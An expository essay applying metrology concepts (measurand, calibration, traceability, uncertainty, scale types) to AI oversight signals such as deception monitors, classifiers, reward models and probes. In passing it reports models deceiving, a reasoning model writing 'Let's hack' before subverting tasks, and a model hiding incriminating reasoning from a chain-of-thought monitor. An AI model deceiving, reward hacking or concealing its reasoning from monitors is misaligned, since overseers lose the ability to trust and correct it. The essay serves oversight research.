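# When an AI oversight signal counts as a measurement rather than an opinion

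## Oversight signals and the basic vocabulary of measurement

An oversight signal is an output of one AI component that people use to decide whether another AI system's behaviour is acceptable. Developers need such signals mostly because a large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants and coding agents, writes far more in a day than their staff could read. They have other models score the text or flag parts of it, and people act on the results. Many of these outputs are numbers, and people tend to quote them the way they quote a weight or a temperature. Metrology, the science of measurement, has fairly strict terms for what must be established before anyone may quote a weight or a temperature that way.

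In a hypothetical case, a developer collects 10,000 transcripts, each the full record of one session with an AI system. A monitor, which is a second AI system that reads such records, flags 300 of them for deception. Someone then reports that 3% of the AI system's behaviour was deceptive. The arithmetic is correct, but 3% is the share of transcripts the monitor flagged, which may differ from the share that were deceptive. If 200 of the flags were false alarms and the monitor missed nothing, the true share would be 1%. If every flag was right but the monitor caught only half of the deceptive transcripts, the true share would be 6%.

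OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, reports that a monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from an older model, o3, and about 2.1% from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking, in conversations representative of real use. OpenAI also tested the monitor on an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, and estimated that 81% of its flags were correct (its precision) and that it caught 84% of the deceptive cases (its recall, or sensitivity). The card first presents the percentages as what the monitor flagged, but a paragraph later uses the term "deception rate". A commentary from AEI, an American think tank, went further and wrote that o3 "had deceptive reasoning" in about 4.8 percent of responses. It gave the precision and recall in the next sentence but didn't connect them to the 4.8% figure.

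To make the invented 3% a measurement of deception, somebody would have to state what counts as deception and which transcripts the figure covers. They would also have to compare the monitor's flags with cases whose status they already know, and say how they came to know it. Finally, they would have to give a range of values that the true share could reasonably take, which involves correcting for false alarms and misses. The alternative is to treat the flags as judgments, like those of a human reviewer, and check them by other means. Philosophers of measurement dispute exactly what separates a measurement from a judgment, but metrologists have a word for each of these requirements.

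### How the four kinds of signal come about

A classifier sorts text into categories. Its developers gather examples, have people or another model label each one (as a request for help with a weapon, say, or as harmless), and train a model to reproduce the labels. The classifier then scores each new prompt or response in every category, usually between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8 and a response scores 0.93, the system blocks it before the user sees it.

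Classifiers are typically used to decide what to block, but they also help filter training data and select material for human review. When OpenAI tested its models on questions about faulty laboratory protocols with web browsing enabled, it ran a classifier over the browsing records to flag cheating, and staff reviewed every flagged record by hand. This kind of review finds false alarms but cannot find cheating that the classifier missed.

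A reward model gives a response a score for quality. People look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer; in some set-ups an AI model does the marking. Engineers then fit a model that takes in a prompt with a response and returns a single number r, and they adjust it until the preferred responses tend to get the higher numbers. In the usual version, the gap between two numbers fixes a predicted probability:

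P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A gap of 0 predicts even odds, and a gap of 2 predicts that people prefer A about 88% of the time. The score is used mainly in training, where a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation procedure shifts the language model towards responses that score well. An operator can also use the score to rank candidate answers and show the user only the top one. Rewards don't have to come from comparisons. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, and used that score as a reward in training.

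A monitor is often an ordinary language model prompted to look for specific behavior in a transcript, such as false claims about finished work or tampering with tests. The transcript may include the actions an AI agent took and its chain of thought, which is the text a reasoning model writes before it answers. The monitor outputs a flag, perhaps with a severity grade and a one-line explanation. OpenAI used a monitor of this sort on a reasoning model during training and found that the model often stated its plans outright, even writing "Let's hack" before it subverted a task.

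Many monitors are language-model judges, which are language models used to grade or compare outputs. Judges are also often used outside monitoring, and they produced the disallowed-content scores in the GPT-5 card. The decisions that depend on monitors and judges have become more consequential. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitoring system that pages staff who can stop a running workload. It also describes alignment evaluations that a model must pass before the company uses it internally.

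A probe is a small model that classifies a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that hold its intermediate results while it processes text. Researchers record the activations for two sorts of examples, such as honest and dishonest statements, and fit the probe to tell them apart. The probe is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products, and converts the sum into a score. This takes very little computation compared with running the language model, so an operator can run a probe on every response and send the high-scoring ones to a slower and more expensive monitor. Probes also appeal to investigators who want evidence about a model that does not depend on what the model writes.

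### The metrologists' terms, with a kitchen scale

The standard dictionary of measurement is the *International vocabulary of metrology* (JCGM, 2012), which metrologists call the VIM. Eight international bodies, including the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), agree on its terms through the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). A kitchen scale can show how the main terms fit together. The VIM lists the electronic balance, along with the voltmeter and the thermometer, as an example of an *indicating measuring instrument*.

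Suppose a cook wants 500 g of flour. The *measurand*, or "quantity intended to be measured", is the mass of the flour without the bowl. The definition refers to intention because, as JCGM's entry *measurand* explains, the quantity an instrument responds to may differ from the one its user wants to measure. A steel rod is slightly longer at 23 °C than at 20 °C, so a user who measures it at 23 °C but wants its length at 20 °C has to correct for the difference. *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology*, a commentary on the dictionary, concludes that analysts must think clearly about what they are going to measure and state it at the start of any publication.

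Evaluators have to define deception before they can count it, and that takes some work. OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking deceived more often than o3 in one category, where the model decided not to cite sources although its instructions required it to. In many of these cases there were no relevant sources to cite, so whether they count as deception depends on the definition.

The cook pours until the display reads 500. That reading is the *indication*, the value the instrument provides. JCGM's entry *indication* adds that it need not be the same kind of quantity as the measurand. The user of an old glass thermometer reads the height of a column of liquid to find the temperature. For the 10,000 transcripts, the indications are flags, and the person writing the report wants to know what share of the transcripts are deceptive.

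To get from the indication to the flour, somebody has to calibrate the scale. JCGM defines *calibration* as a two-step operation "under specified conditions". In the first step the cook puts known weights on the pan and notes what the display shows: 205 for the 200 g weight, 512 for 500 g, 1,024 for 1 kg. Both the weights and the readings come with uncertainties, and the notes have to include them. In the second step the cook turns the table round, so that it leads from a reading to a mass. A reading of 500 then corresponds to about 488 g, and the bread is short of flour. The conditions matter as much as the table. This one holds for a level worktop, a fresh battery and loads between 200 g and 1 kg, and it is no help with 5 g of yeast. (Machine-learning researchers also call a model calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, which is a separate idea.)

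The known weights are the *reference*. They have authority because a laboratory compared them with its own weights, and a national institute compared the laboratory's weights with standards that lead back to the definition of the kilogram. This link is called *traceability*. JCGM's entry *metrological traceability* describes it as a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations, each contributing to the measurement uncertainty". The entry treats traceability as a property of a result, so owning a good scale is not enough. It also warns that a traceable result may still be too uncertain for its purpose or contain mistakes.

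Reference labels, the answers that people treat as correct when they check an oversight signal, do the job that certified weights do for a scale. They can be less stable than weights. To check a language model that graded factual claims, OpenAI had people assess the same claims independently, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI staff looked into the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to spot more of the real errors than the people did. The staff may well be right, but when a scale disagrees with a certified weight, people normally trust the weight, and here the staff sided with the grader over the reference labels in some of the disagreements.

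JCGM defines *measurement uncertainty* as a number describing the spread of the values one attributes to the measurand, given the information one has. For the flour it might be 3 g. It includes the scatter of repeated readings, the uncertainty of the reference weights, and definitional uncertainty, which comes from vagueness in the measurand itself. Flour picks up moisture from the air, for example, and the cook never said whether that moisture counts. JCGM holds that even the most refined measurement leaves an interval of reasonable values, because every definition stops at some finite level of detail. Definitional uncertainty hardly matters for the flour, but it could matter a great deal for a word such as "deceptive".

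All of this goes into the *measurement result*, which is 488 g, give or take 3 g. The 500 on the display is an indication, not the result. People often confuse the two, so JCGM cautions against using "measured value" for an indication. The 3% in the report is likewise an indication of the share of deceptive transcripts, just as the 500 is an indication of the flour's mass.

Both fields use the term *precision*, but with different meanings. In the VIM, *measurement precision* is the agreement among repeated readings, so a scale that shows 512 g every time for the same 500 g weight is precise. A monitor's precision, such as the 81% above, is the share of its flags that are correct.

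The 2012 edition of JCGM's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* says that measurement does not apply to nominal properties, which have no magnitude, such as the colour of a paint sample. Whether a transcript is deceptive seems to be a nominal property, though the share of deceptive transcripts is a number. ISO/IEC's draft of a fourth edition (2026), which went to a vote between April and July 2026, keeps the definition of measurement but adds a chapter on the "examination" of nominal properties, with its own versions of calibration, traceability and uncertainty.

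The definition of uncertainty caused more trouble. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) record a proposal to define it as the doubt about a value that remains after a measurement. Two thirds of about 450 respondents at a webinar liked the idea and half also wanted more justification, but the working group kept the old wording. The minutes also mention a November 2025 workshop where metrologists discussed AI, including the uncertainty of AI classification.

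### What the word "measurement" permits

If two cooks each weigh out 488 g of flour on calibrated scales, they have the same amount, even if the scales are of different makes and one displays 500 g before correction. Their results are comparable because both trace back to the same kilogram. Developers would like to compare AI models in the same way. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for the more severe kinds of misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the flag count works like a reading from a calibrated scale, Astra misbehaved about half as often, but if it is a tally of verdicts, it shows only that the monitor flagged Astra about half as often. This difference matters in practice because OpenAI reports in the same system card that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information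 in its chain of thought. A monitor that reads the chain of thought would then have less to flag, whatever the model did.

A developer might adopt a rule against releasing any model that deceives in more than 1% of transcripts. If the 1% refers to transcripts that a monitor flags, rather than those in which the model actually deceives, the developer can satisfy the rule by making the monitor's prompt more lenient, even if the model deceives just as often. The developer might do this without noticing.

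People use an uncertainty to decide how much room to leave for error. A cook who knows the weight of the flour only to within 100 g needs a more forgiving recipe than one who knows it to within 3 g. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants, applies this reasoning to AI risk. It notes that researchers have only recently begun to study metrology for AI risk, and that current methods generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. It argues that better metrology would reduce the need for large safety margins, make comparisons across systems more reliable and help to locate the capability levels that should trigger action.

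Error bars have to cover the relevant sources of error. OpenAI warns that the confidence intervals on its capability tests reflect only the variation between repeated attempts at the same problems, so they can be too narrow when there are few problems.

Some uses of a signal don't need any of this. A flag that leads a staff member to read a transcript is useful if the reading was worth the time, and the reader can settle the case without knowing the monitor's error rates. The problem in the opening case starts when somebody adds up 300 such flags and divides by 10,000 to get a rate.

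## What separates a measurement from an opinion

Three people work out the floor area of the same house. A visitor walks through it once and says 140 square metres. An estate agent types the number of bathrooms into a program, which returns 140. A surveyor measures each room with a steel tape, adds up the areas and also gets 140. Most people would trust the surveyor's figure most, even though all three figures are the same.

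*The quality of measurement results in terms of the structural features* (Maul, Mari and colleagues, 2018) uses *evaluation* for any process that starts from a property of an object and ends with a value for it. The visitor, the program and the surveyor all evaluate the floor area. Measurements and guesses are therefore both evaluations, so something else has to explain why people trust measurements more. The same problem arises when an examiner uses a rubric, a written list of what earns marks, to give an essay 7 out of 10, or when a language-model judge gives a transcript 7 out of 10 for honesty.

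### Three criteria that fail

The physicist Herbert Dingle proposed in 1950 that measurement is "any precisely specified operation that yields a number". The surveyor's method meets this definition, but so does a visitor's fixed rule, such as judging length and breadth by eye and multiplying them. Multiplying the house number by five also meets it. The psychologist S. S. Stevens similarly counted any consistent and non-random assignment of numbers as measurement in the broad sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*. Under either definition, a judge's score becomes a measurement once somebody fixes the prompt and the settings. Maul and colleagues object that such a criterion admits formalised guesses and precise but arbitrary rules.

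Joel Michell, also a psychologist, instead restricts which properties can be measured. He defines measurement as estimating the ratio between a quantity and a unit of the same kind, so "140 square metres" means that the floor is 140 times as large as one square metre. A property without such ratios can't be measured. This would rule out the judge's 7 unless one transcript can be, say, twice as honest as another. It would also rule out the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by hardness, because the steps between those numbers have no fixed size. Maul and colleagues point out that the criterion excludes many accepted measurements in physics and possibly all of them in the social sciences. It also does little to exclude the visitor, who is estimating a valid quantity in a valid unit.

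Michell's criticism of psychologists is stronger than his definition. He complains that they rarely test whether the attributes they put numbers on have a quantitative structure. Defenders of psychological testing reply that they start with that structure as a hypothesis, and that it gains indirect support when a statistical model fits the answers. Michell's criticism also applies to judges. Anyone who averages scores from 1 to 10 assumes that the step from 5 to 6 is as large as the step from 9 to 10, and that assumption should be tested.

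A third criterion comes from the representational theory of measurement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the most influential mathematical theory in the field. Its proponents define measurement as the construction of a mapping from relations among things to relations among numbers. For the lengths of rods, the mapping φ has to satisfy two conditions:

φ(a) ≥ φ(b) exactly when rod a is at least as long as rod b

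φ(a joined end to end with b) = φ(a) + φ(b)

The theorists use conditions like these to prove which statements about the numbers carry information. An object that is twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in feet. But 60 °C is not twice as hot as 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. The same reasoning explains why it is wrong to divide one hardness number by another.

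The theory's proponents deliberately left out how anyone gets from the thing being measured to a number. The philosopher Henry Kyburg wrote that the theory of measurement was "difficult enough without bringing in the theory of making measurements". *A structural interpretation of measurement and some related epistemological issues* (Mari, Carbone and colleagues, 2017) argues in reply that constructing a scale is a precondition for measuring, not measuring itself. Suppose a judge's scores put 50 transcripts in the same order as a panel of experts does. An order-preserving mapping then exists for those 50, but unless someone knows why it exists, they have little reason to expect it to hold for another transcript.

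### What has to happen inside the process

Mari and colleagues trace all these failures to one habit, treating measurement as a black box and looking only at its inputs and outputs. Two thermometers can give the same output for the same input even though one works by the expansion of a liquid and the other by the electrical resistance of a metal. They fail in different circumstances, and a user has to know how each works to know what those circumstances are. Mari and colleagues argue that the structure of the process makes an evaluation a measurement, and that this structure has to secure object-relatedness and subject-independence.

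A process is *object-related* if its result is about the property in question and nothing else. Mari and colleagues set two conditions for this. The process must interact with the object through that property, or through another property that known laws connect to it. And the result must depend only on that property once the surrounding circumstances are fixed. They write the relation between the property and the instrument as an equation:

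X = f*(Y, Z)

Here Y is the measurand, X is the indication, and Z stands for everything else that affects the indication. To get a result, the user solves the equation for Y using X and Z. For example, a steel tape that is accurate at 20 °C expands at 30 °C, so it reads about a millimetre short over ten metres. The surveyor knows how steel expands and can add the millimetre back.

It is hard to see how anyone could establish what a program responds to purely from the outside. Suppose that its output rises and falls with floor area across a thousand sales records. The program could be responding to floor area or to something that usually goes with it. To find out which, someone has to change one and hold the other still. They could do this without opening the program, but they would first need an idea of what else it might be responding to, and therefore a model of how it works.

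A result is *subject-independent* if it stays the same, and means the same, whoever obtains it or reads it. Maul, Mari and Wilson (2018), in *Intersubjectivity of Measurement Across the Sciences*, imagine two people in different places who measure the hardness of two different objects and report 8 and 7. To conclude that the first object is harder, one needs these premises:

- Hardness can be put on a scale that preserves order.
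- The first object has the value 8 on scale s₁.
- The second object has the value 7 on scale s₂.
- s₁ and s₂ are the same scale.

People easily overlook the last premise, that the two scales are the same, because both reports mention "the hardness scale". Two scales can share a name and still differ, so this premise is an empirical claim, which metrologists support by tracing both results to a common reference. The argument also assumes that both numbers are about hardness, which is the requirement of object-relatedness again. If two companies each run their own judge with the same ten-point rubric and report 8 and 7 for honesty, both assumptions need evidence before anyone can say which company's model is more honest.

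An instrument can satisfy one requirement and fail the other. Mari and colleagues note that an instrument may respond to the right property, but if nobody has calibrated it, other people can't interpret its readings. A well-calibrated instrument can also measure the wrong property if its user ignores the instructions.

Object-relatedness and subject-independence are both matters of degree, which uncertainty expresses. Maul and colleagues connect object-relatedness with definitional uncertainty and with instrumental uncertainty, which arises because the instrument is also sensitive to things other than the property being measured. They connect subject-independence with calibration uncertainty, which includes uncertainty in the definition of the unit and in every standard between the unit and the instrument.

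A poor measurement is therefore still a measurement. Having lost the tape, the surveyor can check their stride against a known distance, pace out the rooms and report 140 square metres, give or take 15. That is too rough for ordering carpet but probably good enough for choosing a boiler. The visitor's guess might be closer to the truth, but nobody can say how close it is likely to be. Maul and colleagues hold that people trust measurement because they know *how much* they can rely on it, whether that is a lot or a little. Some opinions are far more dependable than some measurements, and an expert's track record can be a good reason to rely on their opinion, but it is a different kind of reason.

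### Weighing stars and weighing researchers

Mari and colleagues try their account on a pair of cases that look very different. The first is the mass of a star. Nobody can put a star on a scale, but two stars that orbit each other move in a way that depends on their masses. If r is the distance between them, T the time they take to complete an orbit and G the gravitational constant, their total mass is

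M = 4π²r³ / (GT²)

If we measure distance in Earth-Sun distances, time in years and mass in Suns, this shortens to r³/T². Two stars 20 units apart that take 80 years to orbit each other have a total mass of 8,000/6,400, or 1.25 Suns. The lighter star has the wider orbit, so if one star is 12 units from the common centre and the other is 8, their masses are 0.5 and 0.75 Suns.

The other case is the way many institutions assess a scientist's research performance. They assume that performance shows in the quality of the scientist's publications, that quality shows in the publications' impact, and that impact shows in the standing of the journals that printed them. They then look up each journal's impact factor and take the mean over the scientist's articles. The impact factor is the average number of citations that a journal's articles from the previous two years received in the current year.

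Each procedure has an object and a property, a chain of assumptions linking the property to something observable, and a calculation that anyone can repeat. The procedures differ in how well their assumptions are supported. Physicists accepted the laws of gravitation because those laws had worked in many other cases, and astronomers can check a star's mass in other ways, such as spectroscopy. The assumptions about journals have no such record, and other methods of assessing researchers, such as counting publications or citations to their best-known work, lead to strongly inconsistent rankings. Mari and colleagues conclude that the assessment has "the right structure for being a candidate measurement procedure" but may lack the justification.

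The impact-factor score is almost perfectly subject-independent, since any clerk with the same list of articles gets the same number, but it may still be a poor measure of research performance. Similarly, it is useful for a monitor to return the same flags every time it is run on the same transcripts, but this consistency is not evidence that the flags track deception.

The example also shows a weakness in the account. If structure alone doesn't make a measurement, and justification comes in degrees, the account draws no sharp line between measurement and opinion. Mari and colleagues accept this and call their view pluralistic. They hold that a result's reliability depends on the context, and that a procedure can become a measurement as people learn more. That seems right as a description of how science developed. But anyone who has to decide today how to interpret a monitor's flag rate will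 want a more definite standard, and has to specify how much evidence is enough and of what kind.

### A result is an inference

The philosopher Eran Tal, drawing on case studies with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, emphasizes the inference people make after an instrument has settled. In Tal's *The Epistemology of Measurement* (2012), people measure a physical quantity by using an idealized model of a physical process, with the quantity as one of the model's parameters. They infer a range of values for that parameter from the instrument's indication, using theoretical and statistical assumptions.

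One indication can therefore support several results. The 300 flags among 10,000 transcripts in the opening case led to a rate of 1%, 3% or 6%, depending on the model, which here is the set of assumptions about false alarms and misses. A person who reports 3% without mentioning a model has still used one, because that figure assumes that false alarms and misses cancel out.

Philosophers who favour model-based accounts make two demands, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to guard against picking a model to get the answer one wants. The model's assumptions have to fit what people already know about the quantity, which helps to ensure that they are measuring the intended quantity. The results also have to agree across different instruments, environments and models, which helps to rule out artefacts of one instrument or model.

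Disagreement between instruments is then informative, and Tal asks when it is a sign of error and when it shows that the instruments measure different quantities. Suppose one monitor flags every false statement, and another flags only those that contradict something the AI system had read earlier in the session. Their rates will differ, and adjusting the monitors won't reconcile them, because only the second measures anything like deception.

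### Judgment, prediction and inference

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in their book *Noise* (2021), start from the opposite end. They describe judgment as a measurement in which the instrument is a human mind. An underwriter who sets a premium, like a thermometer, assigns a value on a scale and can be wrong in two ways. The errors may lean in one direction, which is bias, or they may scatter, which is noise. The two combine in a simple formula, in which noise is the standard deviation of the errors:

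mean squared error = bias² + noise²

An organisation can estimate the noise in its judgments by giving the same case to several people and seeing how much their answers differ, even if no one knows the right answer. Developers can and should do the same with an AI judge, by running it repeatedly on one transcript or by comparing several judges.

The view that every judgment is a measurement has a good deal in its favour. The structural account allows a mind to be part of a measuring system, provided that somebody has calibrated it. But the spread among judgments is only one part of the uncertainty. Ten examiners may give exactly the same mark because neat handwriting impresses all of them. Calling every judgment a measurement also removes the distinction the word was meant to draw, between examiners whose marks somebody has checked and those whose marks nobody has.

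Machine-learning engineers tend to say that their models "predict" rather than "measure". The word fits because a model trained on labelled examples learns to reproduce the labels. For instance, Joshua Blumenstock and two colleagues trained a model to estimate wealth in Rwanda from mobile phone records. The model actually predicted an index built from people's answers to eight questions in a phone survey, such as whether they owned a refrigerator or a bicycle. Likewise, a safety classifier predicts what its labellers would have said about a text, and they may be wrong about whether the text is harmful.

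A model can predict its labels well and still be a bad measure of what the labels stand for. If a model's scores correlate at 0.7 with a poverty index, and the index correlates at 0.7 with actual poverty, the scores may not correlate with actual poverty at all. If both correlations are 0.9, the scores' correlation with actual poverty could still be as low as about 0.6. Developers who report only agreement with the labels have therefore skipped the harder part of the work, which is checking how well the labels measure what they are meant to.

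A model trained on labels can still measure something. People set watches by signals that trace back to atomic clocks, and we say that a watch measures time, not that it predicts what an atomic clock would show. The choice between "measure" and "predict" matters most when the model and the labels disagree. Every disagreement is a model error if the goal is to predict the labels, but some may be improvements if the goal is to measure the property behind them, as OpenAI's staff concluded about their grader of factual claims. Anyone who takes the second view must also show which disagreements are improvements.

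A learned model is still an unusual instrument. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, points out that the designers of a traditional instrument start from a physical account of how it works, whereas a learned instrument gets its rule from training data, often without such an account. Some of the reasoning that scientists used to do after the measurement then takes place inside the instrument, where users can't easily inspect it. Two systems with the same specification may rely on different assumptions, and a calibration may hold only for data like the data used for it.

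Boge (2025), in *Models*, denies that scientific models and computer simulations are measuring instruments. Some philosophers have classed them as instruments because physicists can't get a realistic result without them. Boge replies that being indispensable is not enough. A coffee maker is also indispensable if the only technician who can run the apparatus needs coffee first, but that doesn't make it a measuring instrument. An instrument's state has to change *because* the measured system changed. Boge imagines a clairvoyant physicist who foresees every state a system will take and sets a dial to match. The dial is always right, but it measures nothing, because the system has no effect on it. In Boge's view, the same is true of a simulation. When it produces a surprise, the cause lies in the model, the code or the hardware, since the target system did not act on the computer.

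The argument is weaker against oversight signals than it first appears. A monitor doesn't simulate the AI system it watches. It takes the transcript as input, and a different transcript can lead to a different output, so the text can causally affect the flag. But deception can't affect the flag if a model's false claim reads exactly like an honest mistake and nothing else in the transcript distinguishes the two.

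Boge would probably still count the monitor's output as an inference. He counts only the raw signal as an indication, and regards a computer that processes it as an aid to human reasoning. Accepting his view changes little in practice. Whether people call the monitor an instrument or an aid, they need evidence that its output varies because the property varies, which is what object-relatedness requires anyway.

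### Four evaluations compared

Floor area is a clear enough property, and the visitor did look at the rooms, but other people have no way to tell how the rooms led to 140. Suppose the estate agent now compares 200 of the visitor's guesses with surveyed areas and finds that they run 10% low and typically scatter by about 20 square metres. The agent can then correct the visitor's next guess of 140 to about 156, give or take 20. The visitor guesses the same way as before, but because the agent now knows how the guesses relate to surveyed areas, the agent has a crude measuring system, at least for houses like those 200.

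The estate agent's program has the opposite profile. Say it uses the rule

area = 40 + 50 × number of bathrooms

which somebody fitted to surveyed houses in one suburb, with a typical error of 25 square metres. Everything about it is public, and everyone who uses it on the same house gets the same answer. Then an owner turns a bedroom into a second bathroom, and the predicted area jumps by 50 square metres although the walls haven't moved. Another owner builds a large extension without a bathroom, and the prediction stays where it was. Indirect measurement is perfectly respectable when a known law connects the properties, as when someone works out a weight from volume and density. Here the connection is only a habit of the local builders.

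The program is still useful for estimating the total floor area of the suburb, because many of the errors in its predictions would cancel when added up, as long as the builders kept to their habits. Meteorologists do something more sophisticated when they use a model of the atmosphere and nearby readings to estimate past air temperatures in places without thermometers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers see central features of measurement in such estimates, although no signal came from the place itself. But a bathroom count is a poor substitute for a tape measure when an owner wants to know the size of one particular house.

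Whether the examiner's 7 is a measurement depends on what it is supposed to show. If it is the number of rubric points the essay earned, it is mainly a summary. Maul and colleagues separate summaries from measurements with the example of socio-economic status, which researchers often define as a combination of income, education and similar facts. A summary condenses what people already know, whereas a measurement is an inference to something further. If the 7 is supposed to show how well the student writes, the examiner is making such an inference. The student's ability must then have produced the good points in the essay, and a lucky topic or a tired examiner becomes a source of error that somebody must estimate. Examiners who regularly mark the same sample essays can bring their standards closer together, which helps with subject-independence but doesn't settle what "writing well" means.

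Like the examiner, a language-model judge reads a text and returns a mark, and developers can test it on far more cases than any examiner could face. But it shares the bathroom program's weakness. Nobody wrote down the rule it uses to choose a mark, and that rule may depend on features that merely tend to accompany dishonesty, such as a certain tone. Asking the judge to explain its mark produces more text that also needs checking. Techniques for explaining learned models help only to a degree. As Žliobaitė observes, they typically highlight the features associated with an output, which may do little to show whether the measurement is valid.

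Whether a judge's output counts as a measurement therefore depends largely on what people want it to represent. If it is meant to show whether a transcript claims that the tests passed when the log records a failure, anyone can check it against the log, and a developer could calibrate the judge in an afternoon. If it is meant to show how honest the AI system was on a scale from 1 to 10, it is hard to say what to check it against. With the same model and nearly the same prompt, the output could be close to a measurement in the first case and an opinion in the second.

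### Five tests for an oversight signal

These arguments give five tests that anyone can apply to an oversight signal. The tests concern what people have established about the signal, so the results can change even if the model doesn't.

1. *A defined measurand.* Someone has stated which property the signal is about and which cases it covers, precisely enough for informed people to agree on most of them.
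2. *Calibration.* Someone has compared the signal's outputs with cases whose status they knew independently, and has worked out how to get from an output to a value.
3. *Traceability.* The status of those known cases leads back, through documented steps, to a reference that other people accept and can use as well.
4. *Stated uncertainty.* The result comes with a range that allows for vagueness in the definition, for whatever else the signal responds to, and for errors in the reference.
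5. *Known conditions of use.* People know for which inputs and circumstances the calibration holds, and have grounds for thinking that the present case is among them.

The bathroom program could easily pass the first four tests. Floor area has a definition, the measurements of the surveyed houses are traceable to the metre, and the typical error of 25 square metres is accurate for the suburb where somebody calculated it. Only the last test can rule the program out, and only if someone has realised that it counts bathrooms.

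## Defining what the signal is supposed to measure

Suppose a developer asks a language-model judge to rate the safety of an AI system's replies from 1 to 10, with no further instructions. The judge gives one reply a 6, then gives it a 6 again on each of a hundred more runs. The score is consistent, but nobody can tell whether it is correct or calibrate the judge, because the developer hasn't defined what the score measures. It could measure how likely the reply is to hurt someone, how serious the injury would be, or how bad the reply would look in a newspaper.

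JCGM's entry *measurement* requires a quantity to be described before it is measured, in a way that suits how people will use the result. Mari (2006), in *On the Measurand Definition*, discusses the diameter of a bore, a hole drilled in a part. "The diameter" is a good enough definition for rough work but not for accurate work, because a real hole is never perfectly round and so has many diameters. An engineer fitting a shaft needs the width of the largest cylinder that will go in, whereas one estimating oil flow through the hole needs something closer to an average.

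Flag rates need the same care, even when everyone agrees on what deception is. If 10,000 transcripts contain 20 responses each, and 100 of the transcripts contain one deceptive response each, the AI system deceived people in 1% of transcripts but 0.05% of responses. Both figures are correct, so a release rule with a 1% limit has to specify whether the limit applies to transcripts or responses.

### What the numbers allow

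A definition also determines what kind of scale the property has, and therefore which calculations make sense. S. S. Stevens distinguished four kinds of scale. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) applies them to classifiers, whose outputs are mostly nominal.

| Scale | What one can say about two values | Familiar example | Oversight output | Typical value one may report |
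|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Blood group | A flag, or a category such as "weapons" | Most common category |
| Ordinal | Higher or lower | Stage of cancer | A severity grade from 1 to 5 | Median |
| Interval | How far apart | Calendar year | At best, reward scores for answers to one prompt | Mean |
| Ratio | How many times as large | Mass | The share of transcripts flagged | Mean |

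People most often make mistakes with severity grades, which only rank incidents from less to more severe. If a monitor grades three incidents from each of two AI systems, system A might get 3, 3 and 3, and system B 1, 2 and 5. The averages are 3 for A and about 2.7 for B, so A looks slightly worse. But if the harm behind grades 1 to 5 is 1, 2, 5, 20 and 100, the same grades give A an average harm of 5 and B about 34, so B is worse.

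The median is safer in one respect, because A's median of 3 stays higher than B's median of 2 however one spaces the grades. But it doesn't reflect how bad B's worst incident was, which may matter most to the people in charge. They could instead report the share of incidents graded 4 or above, which is zero for A and a third for B. This share is a proper quantity and doesn't depend on the spacing of the grades.

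Few developers of safety tests justify their severity grades. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests for comparing AI systems. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. For their own benchmark on conversations with teenagers about mental health, they took a clinical scale with levels 0 to 3 and asked experts to help convert it. The levels became 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The step from level 2 to level 3 therefore counts six times as much as the step from 0 to 1, whereas an average of the raw levels would have treated the two steps as equal. Because the experts' numbers are stated, other people can dispute them.

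A severity grade can be a measurement. ISO's *Quantities and units*, the first chapter of the 2012 VIM, lists Rockwell hardness, octane number and a patient's own rating of abdominal pain from zero to five as examples of ordinal quantities. It adds that a conventional measurement procedure defines such a quantity. Two severity judges with different prompts may therefore be measuring different quantities.

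Classifier scores are easy to misread too, because their range of 0 to 1 makes them look like values on a ratio scale. A reply with a toxicity score of 0.8 isn't necessarily twice as toxic as one with 0.4. As Yu and colleagues point out, halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve anyone's exposure to harm, since hardly anyone has checked how the scale relates to what happens to users.

### Measuring and examining

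A single flag is on the nominal scale, so a metrologist would say that it comes from *examining* a transcript, not measuring it, just as a laboratory examines blood to find its group. JCGM does treat counting as measurement, so a developer can measure how many transcripts are deceptive by examining each one and counting the deceptive ones. Mistakes in the examinations carry over into the count.

Metrologists disagree about whether this distinction is worth keeping. JCGM's *Template for comments and convener's observations* (2023) collects objections to an earlier draft of the fourth edition of the VIM, with replies from the working group. One commenter wrote that chemists already call identifying a substance qualitative measurement, and that new words would only confuse them. Germany's national metrology institute, the PTB, suggested deleting the chapter on nominal properties, arguing that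 examination doesn't belong to metrology as the VIM defines it. The working group replied to both that the scope of "measurement" was a strategic question, and kept the separate chapter.

The working group rejected another commenter's assumption that nominal properties are subjective, replying that the two characteristics are unrelated. Blood group, for example, is nominal but not a matter of opinion. A flag is therefore not an opinion merely because its value is yes or no.

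The fourth edition of the VIM takes most of its terms for nominal properties, including *examinand*, the counterpart of measurand, from a 2018 vocabulary for clinical laboratories. According to ISO/IEC's draft, the working group considered whether ordinal properties should still count as quantities and decided that they should, mainly to keep changes small. Changes to the VIM matter because 454 ISO standards refer to it.

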